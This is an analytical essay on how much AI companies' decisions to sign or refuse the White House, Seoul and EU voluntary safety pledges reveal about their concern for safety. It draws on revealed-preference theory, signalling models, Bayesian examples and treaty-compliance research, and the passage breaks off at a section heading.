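# What AI developers' decisions to sign voluntary safety pledges can and cannot reveal

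## The pledges offered to AI developers and who signed them

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public safety promises that named AI companies, called signatories, make, usually at a government's request and with no law requiring them to. Three such pledges attracted most large developers between 2023 and 2025: the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

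As far as outsiders can tell, the signatories differ a great deal in how they handle safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen White House signatories on their public disclosures, and the scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. At Seoul, every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, which explains how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tally by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates advanced models, twelve signatories had published a framework and six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Because companies with very different records signed the same pledges, an outsider cannot infer a company's record from its signature alone. Whether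 a signature reveals anything depends on the terms of the pledge and on whether the company was free to refuse.

### The White House commitments

President Biden convened the first seven signatories on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of that day's fact sheet, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

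The companies made eight promises. Their own staff and outside experts would attack new models before release to find dangerous faults, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers would check, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could self-replicate. The companies would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model's limits and safety test results. The two loosest promises were to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

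How much of this applied to a given company depended on one sentence about scope, which the White House rewrote between the first and second rounds. In July, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) limited any promise that mentioned particular models to those more powerful overall than everything then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In September, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. A developer well behind the leaders could have accepted the July wording and released one model after another without having to keep the promises about models. Under the September wording, those promises would apply to its next, more powerful model.

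Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to inform the public about it. EPIC, an American privacy group, similarly complained that there was no method for holding companies to account in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a statement released three days after the first signing. Some of the promises called for outside scrutiny of commercial systems, but O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, found no detail on who would carry it out.

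The commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them and no legal advantage for those that kept them. Signatories said only that they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The same administration's executive order on AI, which Biden issued in October 2023, was revoked after he left office, but the commitments, as Wang and colleagues note, stayed in place.

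### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge focused more narrowly on the most severe risks from the most capable models, but had a wider membership. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had already signed at the White House: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI. The newcomers were xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese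 developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each company promised to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit. AGORA's copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what the framework had to cover. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguard would be enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

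That last clause goes well beyond anything in the White House text, but much of the rest of the Seoul pledge does not. The signatories also affirm a list of current best practices, which comes before the thresholds in the text and follows the eight White House promises almost item by item. For the nine companies that had signed in 2023, this part repeated what they had already promised, and anything new was in the framework.

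The companies also kept considerable discretion over the framework. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains why publicly. It may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments cover only "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so a company whose models trail the leaders has little to assess.

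As with the White House pledges, no outside body monitors the promises, and companies that break them face no sanction. Signatories have to explain "how, if at all", outsiders help check their adherence, so a company could comply by reporting that nobody does. Signing brings no legal benefit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), a reporter asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

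### The EU Code of Practice

The European pledge is based on a statute, the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is one way for a provider to show that it meets them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants, including AI companies, took part.

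The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The Transparency chapter has providers document their models on a standard form, and the Copyright chapter has them adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

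A provider must meet the Act's duties whether or not it signs, and the European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations of its own. Signing changes how a company proves compliance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory can rely on the Code as its proof, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models, concentrates on whether the company adheres to it. A non-signatory must report the measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the rest.

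Monitoring and penalties also exist, but they were phased in. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission said it would enforce the Act's obligations on these providers with fines from 2 August 2026. Signing has limited legal weight, because any fine would be for breaching the Act and a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but it still has much more than signing either of the other two pledges. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

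### Smaller pledges

Developers have also been offered several lesser pledges besides these three. Canada issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced generative AI in 2023. At the Seoul summit, fourteen companies signed a second, looser promise to work with governments and each other on AI safety. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that six of them had not accepted the commitments on risk thresholds.

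In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these strongly similar to the Seoul text, including a promise of red-teaming for severe threats. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed at the Seoul summit, so the Seoul list alone does not show that DeepSeek later accepted comparable promises in China.

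### Absence and refusal

Revealed preference means inferring what someone values from what they chose when they had other options, so the inference fails if they never had the choice. A company's absence from a list of signatories therefore counts as a choice only if we know that it was offered the pledge and what it then decided. A company may be missing because no government asked it, because the pledge didn't apply to anything it did, or because it declined. Three cases from the White House rounds show how easily these reasons are confused. Meta's chief executive was missing from the White House meeting of AI company heads in May 2023 because he wasn't invited, Fortune (2023) reported, and Meta signed in July. In *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, Seamans remarked on the absence of Apple and xAI from the first seven signatories. Apple signed a year later,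 after announcing its own AI products, and the White House's special adviser on AI told Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024) that the signature was a "natural outgrowth" of that launch. Elon Musk had launched xAI in the same month as the first signing, according to The Washington Times (2023), and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House ever asked the company to sign or whether its leaders declined.

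The table applies that rule to the main developers. "Not listed" means only that the company's name does not appear on the official list.

| Developer | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| Google | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
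| Microsoft | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| Meta | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | **Documented refusal**, July 2025 |
| Inflection AI | Signed July 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Not listed |
| Cohere | Signed September 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| IBM | Signed September 2023 | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed September 2023 | Signed February 2025 | Not listed |
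| Apple | Signed July 2024 | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | Not listed | Signed May 2024 | Safety and Security only; **documented opt-out** from the other two chapters |
| Mistral AI | Not listed | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | Signed May 2024 | Not listed |
| MiniMax | Not listed | Signed February 2025 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Meta is the only company in the table known to have turned down a whole pledge, the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025 and cited legal uncertainty among the reasons (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). xAI also made a choice when it signed only one of the code's three chapters, since it was offered all three.

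The other gaps in the European column are harder to interpret. The Commission said it would invite every provider with existing or planned operations in the EU market, so any such company was certainly invited, whereas companies missing from the White House list may not have been. But the Code has no closing date, and a company that has not signed may have decided against it, may still be deciding, or may have no model on the European market. Silence from Apple or Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence than Kaplan's statement, though perhaps slightly more informative than xAI's absence from the White House list in July 2023.

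The European list also changes. An earlier version from the European Commission had 28 full signatories and the later one has 21, because eight names are gone and one is new. None of the eight is a developer in the table. In July 2026 Meta signed another European document, a code on labelling AI-generated content, but PPC Land stresses that this is a different text from the one Meta had refused a year earlier. Signing it therefore does not show that Meta changed its mind about the earlier text.

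## The view that signing reveals a company's concern for safety

The most direct explanation for why a company signs a safety pledge is that it cares about safety. This view assumes that developers, even self-interested ones, differ in how much money, speed or secrecy they would give up to make their models safer, and that those who would give up more are more willing to promise it publicly. Signing also risks embarrassment, because employees, journalists and legislators can hold a company's later conduct against its pledge. A company that doesn't intend to do the work could avoid that risk by not signing. If enough careless companies reason this way, careful companies will make up a larger share of the signatories than of the industry as a whole.

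A company's concern for safety has to mean the weight it gives safety in its decisions against profit, speed and everything else, since a company can hardly have feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who treat preferences as states of mind deny that institutions have preferences, although an institution may still behave in ways that an observer can interpret as choosing. Other philosophers hold that a preference is real to the extent that it helps to explain and predict behaviour, which is a useful standard here. If a signature reveals how much weight a company gives to safety, it should also help to predict what the company does when the safer option costs it money.

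### What a choice reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, so that economists could avoid making claims about what people feel. According to the book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, someone who takes x when she could have had y reveals that she prefers x or is indifferent between the two. The weak axiom of revealed preference also requires her to be consistent, so if she once takes x when y is available, she never takes y but not x when both are available. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can use them to rank all her options.

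A developer that signs a pledge it was free to refuse reveals that it preferred signing to not signing, or was indifferent. This doesn't show that it prefers safety. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) objected that people's choices also reflect the norms they follow and the strategic situation they are in. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent out of loyalty to a code, an observer who infers their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, when each may care only about their own.

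The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example. Erna, a dinner guest, turns down the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her host would learn about her manners from the refusal, but nothing about her taste in fruit. A chief executive who is invited by the White House to sign a pledge, and knows that rivals have accepted, may sign for much the same reason.

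Norms of this kind make the inference harder, but not impossible. Suzumura (2008) showed that economists can adapt the axioms so that choices count as rational relative to an outside norm, but the observer then has to know which norm applied. For safety pledges, this is a reason to compare companies that received the same invitation at about the same time. Amazon and Apple signed the White House commitments a year apart, so they may have been under quite different pressure.

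Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb because he does not know that Juliet is alive. If his choice alone revealed his preferences, it would show that he preferred death to eloping with her. Similarly, a developer that cares a great deal about safety might turn down a pledge because it thinks the pledge's tests are worthless, and an outsider who did not know this would mistake the refusal for indifference.

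### A rule for when a company signs

A simple decision rule brings these influences together. Suppose that a company signs a pledge if

aV + R + L − C > 0

where a is the weight the company puts on safety, V is the additional safety it thinks signing would bring about, R is the benefit to its reputation, L is any legal benefit, and C is the added cost. Both V and C count only what goes beyond the company's existing plans. If R, L and C are sums of money, then aV is the most that the company would pay for the additional safety.

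Rearranging the terms shows that if a company signs, aV must be greater than C − R − L. In an invented example, a pledge would cost a company $10 million in extra testing, and signing would bring $4 million in goodwill and no legal benefit. If the company signs, it must value the additional safety at more than $6 million. If the goodwill were instead worth $12 million, the company would gain $2 million by signing even if it placed no value on safety, so its signature would no longer set any minimum on a.

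Outsiders rarely know any of these amounts. A signature gives them one inequality with five unknowns, and if R is large enough, every value of a satisfies it, including zero. A refusal sets a maximum for a, but it is just as hard to interpret. The company might have a low a, face unusually high costs, or think the pledge would achieve little. V could even be negative, for example if safety staff would have to leave useful work to fill in forms. In that case, caring more about safety makes a company less inclined to sign.

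The inference fails completely when a pledge changes nothing. If a company already does everything in the text and would have continued anyway, signing adds no safety and no cost. V and C are then both zero, and the rule becomes R + L > 0, which doesn't include a, the weight on safety. A company that would spend half its revenue on safety and a company that would spend nothing face the same decision, so outsiders learn nothing about a from either signature. Much of the Seoul text came close to this for the nine companies that signed at both the White House and Seoul, provided they were keeping the promises they had already made. The most careful companies may therefore reveal the least about a when they sign, because they have the least left to add.

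C also depends on whether the company means to comply. Suppose a company in the first example plans to sign and then skip the $10 million of testing. It puts the chance of exposure at 20 per cent and the damage from exposure at $15 million, so its expected loss is $3 million. It gains $4 million in goodwill, so it expects to come out $1 million ahead without making anything safer. The White House and Seoul pledges had no outside monitor and no penalty for breach, so a company could have signed them on this basis.

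### When cost makes a signature informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the labour market to explain how an act can convey information even when people have reason to pretend. Employers cannot directly see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can indicate ability even when the course teaches nothing useful. In an invented example, a degree raises lifetime pay by 10 units, and the effort of getting one is equivalent to losing 6 units of pay for an able student and 14 for a less able one. Only the able enrol, so employers are right to pay graduates more. If the effort were equivalent to only 8 units for less able students, everyone would enrol and a degree would no longer indicate ability.

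An act is therefore a reliable signal only if it is worthwhile for those who have the quality and not for those who lack it; a high cost alone is not enough. A safety pledge could meet this condition in two ways. All companies might face the same added cost, and only those with a high value of a might think the extra safety worth it. Or the cost might differ, because a careful developer already employs people to test its models and a careless one would have to hire them. In the second case, signing is informative even though the careful company changes nothing, because a careless company would have to change a good deal to comply. Outsiders learn directly that the company has certain practices, but not why it adopted them. In both cases, a careless company must expect to be worse off if it signs, either from complying or from the consequences of not complying.

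What signing reveals also depends on whether the burden falls when a company signs or only if it breaks its pledge. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways in which national leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands, by taking a public position that will lose them support at home if they fail to follow through. A developer sinks costs if it has to build a testing team before a government will accept its signature. It ties its hands if it makes a promise that customers, staff or courts will punish it for breaking. A penalty for breach falls on companies that signed in bad faith and spares those that keep their word. Upfront expenses fall on both, so they deter only companies with too little to gain from signing.

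The White House and Seoul pledges required companies to do almost nothing on the day they signed. The first Seoul signatories had about nine months before their safety frameworks were due. So if signing was a costly signal, that was almost entirely because a company would suffer damage if people caught it breaking its pledge.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction between commitments and costly signals to international institutions, which can influence states through either mechanism. Scholars had often confused the two. The distinction also applies to AI developers. A pledge acts as a commitment if it changes what a company does after signing, and as a signal if it shows others what the company was already like. It could therefore bind a company that had never cared about safety, or reveal the concern of a company whose conduct it did not change. Only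 the signaling effect is evidence for the view that signatories were the more careful companies to begin with.

Real acts often mix the two kinds of cost. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens next, and it also improves a state's chances if war breaks out. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects together and found that bluffing is possible, contrary to models that contain only one of them. A safety framework is also a mixture, because a company spends staff time writing it and then gives its critics a text to quote. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the company is sincere merely because the document was expensive to produce.

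A signal can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and two of the difficulties it describes also apply to companies. First, the sender's aims may change after the signal, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. A signature from 2023 is therefore evidence about the people who were running the company then. Second, the gains from breaking a promise may grow. Patell and Guest point out that a promise is credible only if the loss from breaking it exceeds what even an aggressive actor would gain. The prospect of some bad publicity might have been enough to keep a developer to its word in 2023, when less depended on releasing a model first, but might not be enough later.

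In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers. She argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on its own, because it would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. She would ask, among other things, how hard a signal is to send without doing what it is supposed to show. Companies face a dilemma, in her account, because they can send undemanding signals without changing much, while a demanding signal may be incompatible with competitive success. If that is right, a pledge that nearly every large developer signs probably demands little. But Rosenstock adds that the meaning of a message depends just as much on the messages that were not sent, which is a reason to pay attention to the companies that decline to sign.

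### How much one decision should change an outsider's mind

How much a signature reveals depends on how often careful companies sign compared with how often indifferent ones do. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the signature's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the decision carries no information. By Bayes' rule, an outsider who sees a company sign should multiply their prior odds that it is careful by this ratio.

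In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 are safety-minded and 100 are indifferent to safety, so an outsider who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 50 per cent chance of being safety-minded. If a government offers them all an easy pledge, most companies of both kinds sign. If it instead offers a demanding pledge, most of the indifferent companies and some of the safety-minded ones decline.

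| Invented example | Easy pledge | Demanding pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded companies that sign | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Indifferent companies that sign | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of a signature | 1.19 | 3.5 |
| Chance that a signatory is safety-minded | 54% (95 of 175) | 78% (70 of 90) |
| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Chance that a refuser is safety-minded | 20% (5 of 25) | 27% (30 of 110) |

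With the easy pledge, a signature raises the estimated chance that a company is safety-minded only slightly, from 50 to 54 per cent, while a refusal lowers it to 20 per cent. Refusals are more informative because safety-minded companies almost never refuse, but they are rare, at 25 out of 200.

Signing the demanding pledge is much stronger evidence of concern for safety than signing a less demanding one, and it raises the outsider's estimate that the company is safety-minded substantially, to 78 per cent. Refusing is slightly weaker evidence against a company, since many safety-minded companies also decline, perhaps because of the expense or because they doubt that the pledge would help. The result still depends on the outsider's initial estimate. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would reach only 47 per cent after the company signed the demanding pledge.

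The example assumes that every company was invited to sign. If a tenth of each group was never invited, and outsiders can't tell those companies from the ones that declined, then on average 14.5 safety-minded and 28 indifferent companies would be missing from the easy pledge's list. The chance that a missing company is safety-minded would rise from 20 to 34 per cent. Absence from a list is therefore much weaker evidence of indifference than a known refusal, and for most of the companies missing from the White House list, outsiders can't tell whether they refused.

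Nobody has measured the real percentages. To estimate them, a researcher would need a way to identify safety-minded companies without relying on whether they signed. The example shows how the strength of the evidence depends on the pledge, but not how careful any actual signatory is.

### Reading the pattern across many pledges

A more ambitious version of the view infers a company's priorities from the whole pattern of pledges it accepts and turns down. Political scientists developed this approach for states and treaties. Yonatan Lupu has estimated governments' preferences from the treaties they joined, and Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* does the same with nuclear nonproliferation agreements.

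Kaplow explains the logic with three imaginary states. A wants a little of some policy, B wants more and C wants the most, and each will join any treaty that does not go beyond what it wants. All three join a weak treaty, and an observer learns only that each wants at least what it requires. B and C join a stricter treaty, and C alone joins the strictest. Although each decision was a yes or no, the observer can now rank the three states by how much of the policy they want.

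Real treaties do not come labelled with their strictness, and states join them for all sorts of reasons. Kaplow therefore uses a statistical method called item response theory, which is easiest to understand through school examinations. A pupil's ability is hidden, but the answers are visible. Hard questions distinguish the strongest pupils from the rest, badly written ones distinguish nobody, and a question that the whole class gets right is no help in ranking the class. In a simple form of the model, the chance that a state joins a treaty increases with

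b(θ − d)

where θ is the state's underlying support for the policy, d is the amount of support the treaty calls for, and b measures how sharply the treaty separates supporters from others. The researcher has only a table of who joined what, and the model estimates all three quantities from it together.

Kaplow fitted a model of this type to 22 nuclear agreements, letting each state's score depend on its score the year before. The results are more informative than a count of memberships. For example, the United States fell from 27th place in 1990 to 111th in 2010, although its own score barely changed, because other states had become more supportive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the best known of the agreements, revealed only a middling amount about its members, which is less surprising given that nine states have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to it.

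The scores also helped predict how governments treat one another. When a state pursued or possessed nuclear weapons, other states were less likely to sanction it, or to consider or carry out an attack on its nuclear facilities, if its memberships suggested stronger support for non-proliferation. Kaplow takes this as a sign that governments learn about each other's preferences from patterns of membership. It is weaker evidence that their inferences are correct, because the test measured how other states reacted, not what the scored states later did.

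The arithmetic supports this view more strongly for demanding pledges than for easy ones. In the invented example, an AI company that signs two easy pledges and a demanding one has an 83 per cent chance of being safety-minded, while one that signs the easy two and refuses the demanding one has a 35 per cent chance. Signing three easy pledges raises the estimate only from 50 to 63 per cent, and even that is too high, because the calculation treats the decisions as independent. If a company signs every pledge for publicity, its third signature adds no evidence to its first.

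There are far too few pledges and developers for the method to work. Kaplow had 22 agreements and well over a hundred states, observed over decades, whereas there are only three main pledges and sixteen main developers. Seven of those developers signed all three pledges, so they would receive the same score and the model could not rank them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes a related point about revealed preference in general, that an observer can't tell a preference from indifference if someone has chosen only a few times.

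More signatures would not fix all of this, because Kaplow's method rests on assumptions that fit treaties better than AI pledges. He argues that joining most nuclear agreements requires something of a state in advance, such as reporting, inspections or the effort of ratification. He also argues that states face little outside pressure to join the more obscure ones, so the most likely reason for joining is support for the policy. The White House and Seoul pledges differed on both points. Companies had to do almost nothing up front to join, and governments announced their names to the world's press.

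A signing record is also hard to interpret without knowing how many pledges the company could have signed. Kaplow points out that Costa Rica in 1960 and India in 2000 had each joined none of the agreements open to them, but Costa Rica could have joined only one and India seven. A simple share of memberships treats the two alike. For AI developers whose invitations are unknown, even that share is uncertain. Zhipu AI, which signed only at Seoul, accepted every invitation it received if that was the only one, but only a third of them if it was invited to sign all three pledges.

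The method also works best when pledges differ mainly in how much they require on a single issue. The European Code, the most demanding of the three pledges and the only one Meta refused, covers more than severe risks, so Meta's record fits the method less well than it first appears to. Ranking companies by number of signatures would place xAI, which accepted only the Code's safety chapter, below a company that accepted the whole Code, even though both accepted the same text on severe risks.

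### What the view predicts

If companies sign because they are concerned about safety, fewer should sign as a pledge's terms become more demanding, and those that still sign should have better safety records, judged by other evidence. A company that signs a demanding pledge should usually be willing to sign a lighter one about the same risks, if offered one. Refusals should come mostly from companies with weaker records, or from companies that can explain why the pledge would do little for safety and that take other precautions instead.

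The view also implies that signatories should keep their promises after the threat of regulation recedes, including expensive promises that outsiders cannot easily check, such as protecting model weights. The reputational and legal benefits of signing vary with the political climate, but how much a company cares about safety should not change merely because a government has lost interest. If a company drops its promises as soon as attention moves elsewhere, it probably signed mainly for those benefits. A change of leadership could produce the same result, so dropped promises count most against the view when the same people stayed in charge.

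Companies that care about safety should also ask for different terms while a pledge is being drafted. A company that signs only for the publicity wants the loosest text that will earn it, because every additional requirement raises C without raising R. A company with a high a should sometimes want stricter text because it values the additional safety more than the cost. But a company may also want strict terms if it already meets them and would like its rivals to bear the expense, so its lobbying reveals most when it asks for something it would have to pay for itself.

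## The view that companies signed because they already did what was asked

A company that already does everything in a pledge gives up nothing by signing it. If the White House and Seoul pledges mostly described what leading developers were already doing, nearly all of those developers would have signed, even if they cared little about safety. That would explain why outsiders know of so few refusals.

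### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. By the early 1990s, some scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties, even though other states rarely punish those that don't. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, or social and economic changes that nobody controlled. They concluded that technical help and better ways to settle disputes improve cooperation more than penalties do.

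Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the findings but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or only that they make promises that are easy to keep.

The article compares this to a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music, so she can learn little from counting mistakes unless she accounts for how hard the pieces were.

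For treaties, Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so the article suggests two rough substitutes, either what they were doing when they signed or a projection of the trend up to then.

A model of two countries shows why depth matters. Without a treaty, each charges tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more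 than about 37 per cent. Without strong enforcement, then, states can either make shallow treaties or expect violations of deep ones.

Several treaties with high compliance seem to have required little change. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, and the second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limited their use. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set ambitious limits on warships with little effective enforcement, and Japan, Italy and the United States all violated it. When states agreed on much lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed each country's power to veto rulings against it.

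There is some evidence against this view. Arms treaties from around the end of the Cold War prescribed large cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that some agreements without enforcement require large changes, but they doubt that these treaties required as much as they appear to, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was gone.

Their argument about keeping promises also applies to making them, since a party with little reason to break a promise has little reason to refuse it. The argument is strongest when the parties influence the terms, as they did at the White House. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* (2023), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the vagueness of the terms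 might reflect what the companies were willing to accept.

### How much the eight White House promises added

The White House promises on testing and reporting came closest to existing practice. The DeepLearning.AI article described every promise except watermarking as relatively easy to fulfil. It noted that many established companies already used independent testers and that some published papers on the risks of their research. OpenAI, for instance, had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and published an account of their findings. Seamans thought that all seven companies surely tested their products already, but that having outsiders do some of the testing was new.

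In the detailed July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised outside testing and a public report for every major new model within the text's scope, which turned an occasional practice into a regular one. But they kept much of their freedom over what the testing would involve. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not promised to let test results decide whether they released a model, or to have outsiders test the final version rather than an earlier one.

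The two loosest promises, on societal risks and on problems such as climate change, required even less. Leading companies already had projects in both areas, and neither promise set a minimum amount of work. But the promise on societal risks included a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" at a time when technology companies had been cutting those teams, as Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Tech Brew. The two ways of estimating depth give different answers here. A promise to keep such a team added nothing to what companies were doing in July 2023, but compared with the trend, it might have meant stopping cuts that would otherwise have continued.

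Protecting model weights probably required more work, though companies had their own reasons to do it. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, researcher Tim Fist observed that training an advanced system cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company would not want anyone to steal it. The companies promised to limit access to staff who needed it and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. Another CNAS researcher, Bill Drexel, thought that newer laboratories in particular might underestimate Chinese efforts to steal their models. For them, the promise may have meant building defences that Google or Microsoft already had. But each company promised to protect its weights only as well as it protected its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor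 security overall promised less than one with good security.

The promise to reward outsiders for reporting faults was easier to keep. A company with a bug bounty, which pays people who find security holes in its software, could comply by adding its AI systems to the list of eligible products.

The companies' promise to establish or join a forum for sharing information about risks required a new institution. Five days after the signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety standards. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. The four had probably planned the forum before they signed, since five days is little time to create one. Ee and O'Brien add that the White House's endorsement may have eased fears that cooperation between competitors would break antitrust law. If so, signing made it easier for companies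 to do something they already wanted to do.

Watermarking, or marking content as AI-generated, was the clearest case of new work. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* (2023) that most of the promises were vague enough for companies to declare success without doing much new. He thought watermarking was different because outsiders could check it and because it could drive users away. For example, a business that generates its marketing copy with AI may not want readers to know. But the promise covered only audio and images, so it excluded Ng's example. Anthropic had nothing to watermark because its Claude 2 produced only text. For the other companies, the promise applied to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, and it set no deadline for developing one.

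The promises added little for a company like OpenAI, whose own announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*, described signing as part of an effort to "continue to pilot and refine" its practices. But they did add something. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence patchy, which would be surprising if the companies had already been doing everything they promised.

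### The models that the promises covered

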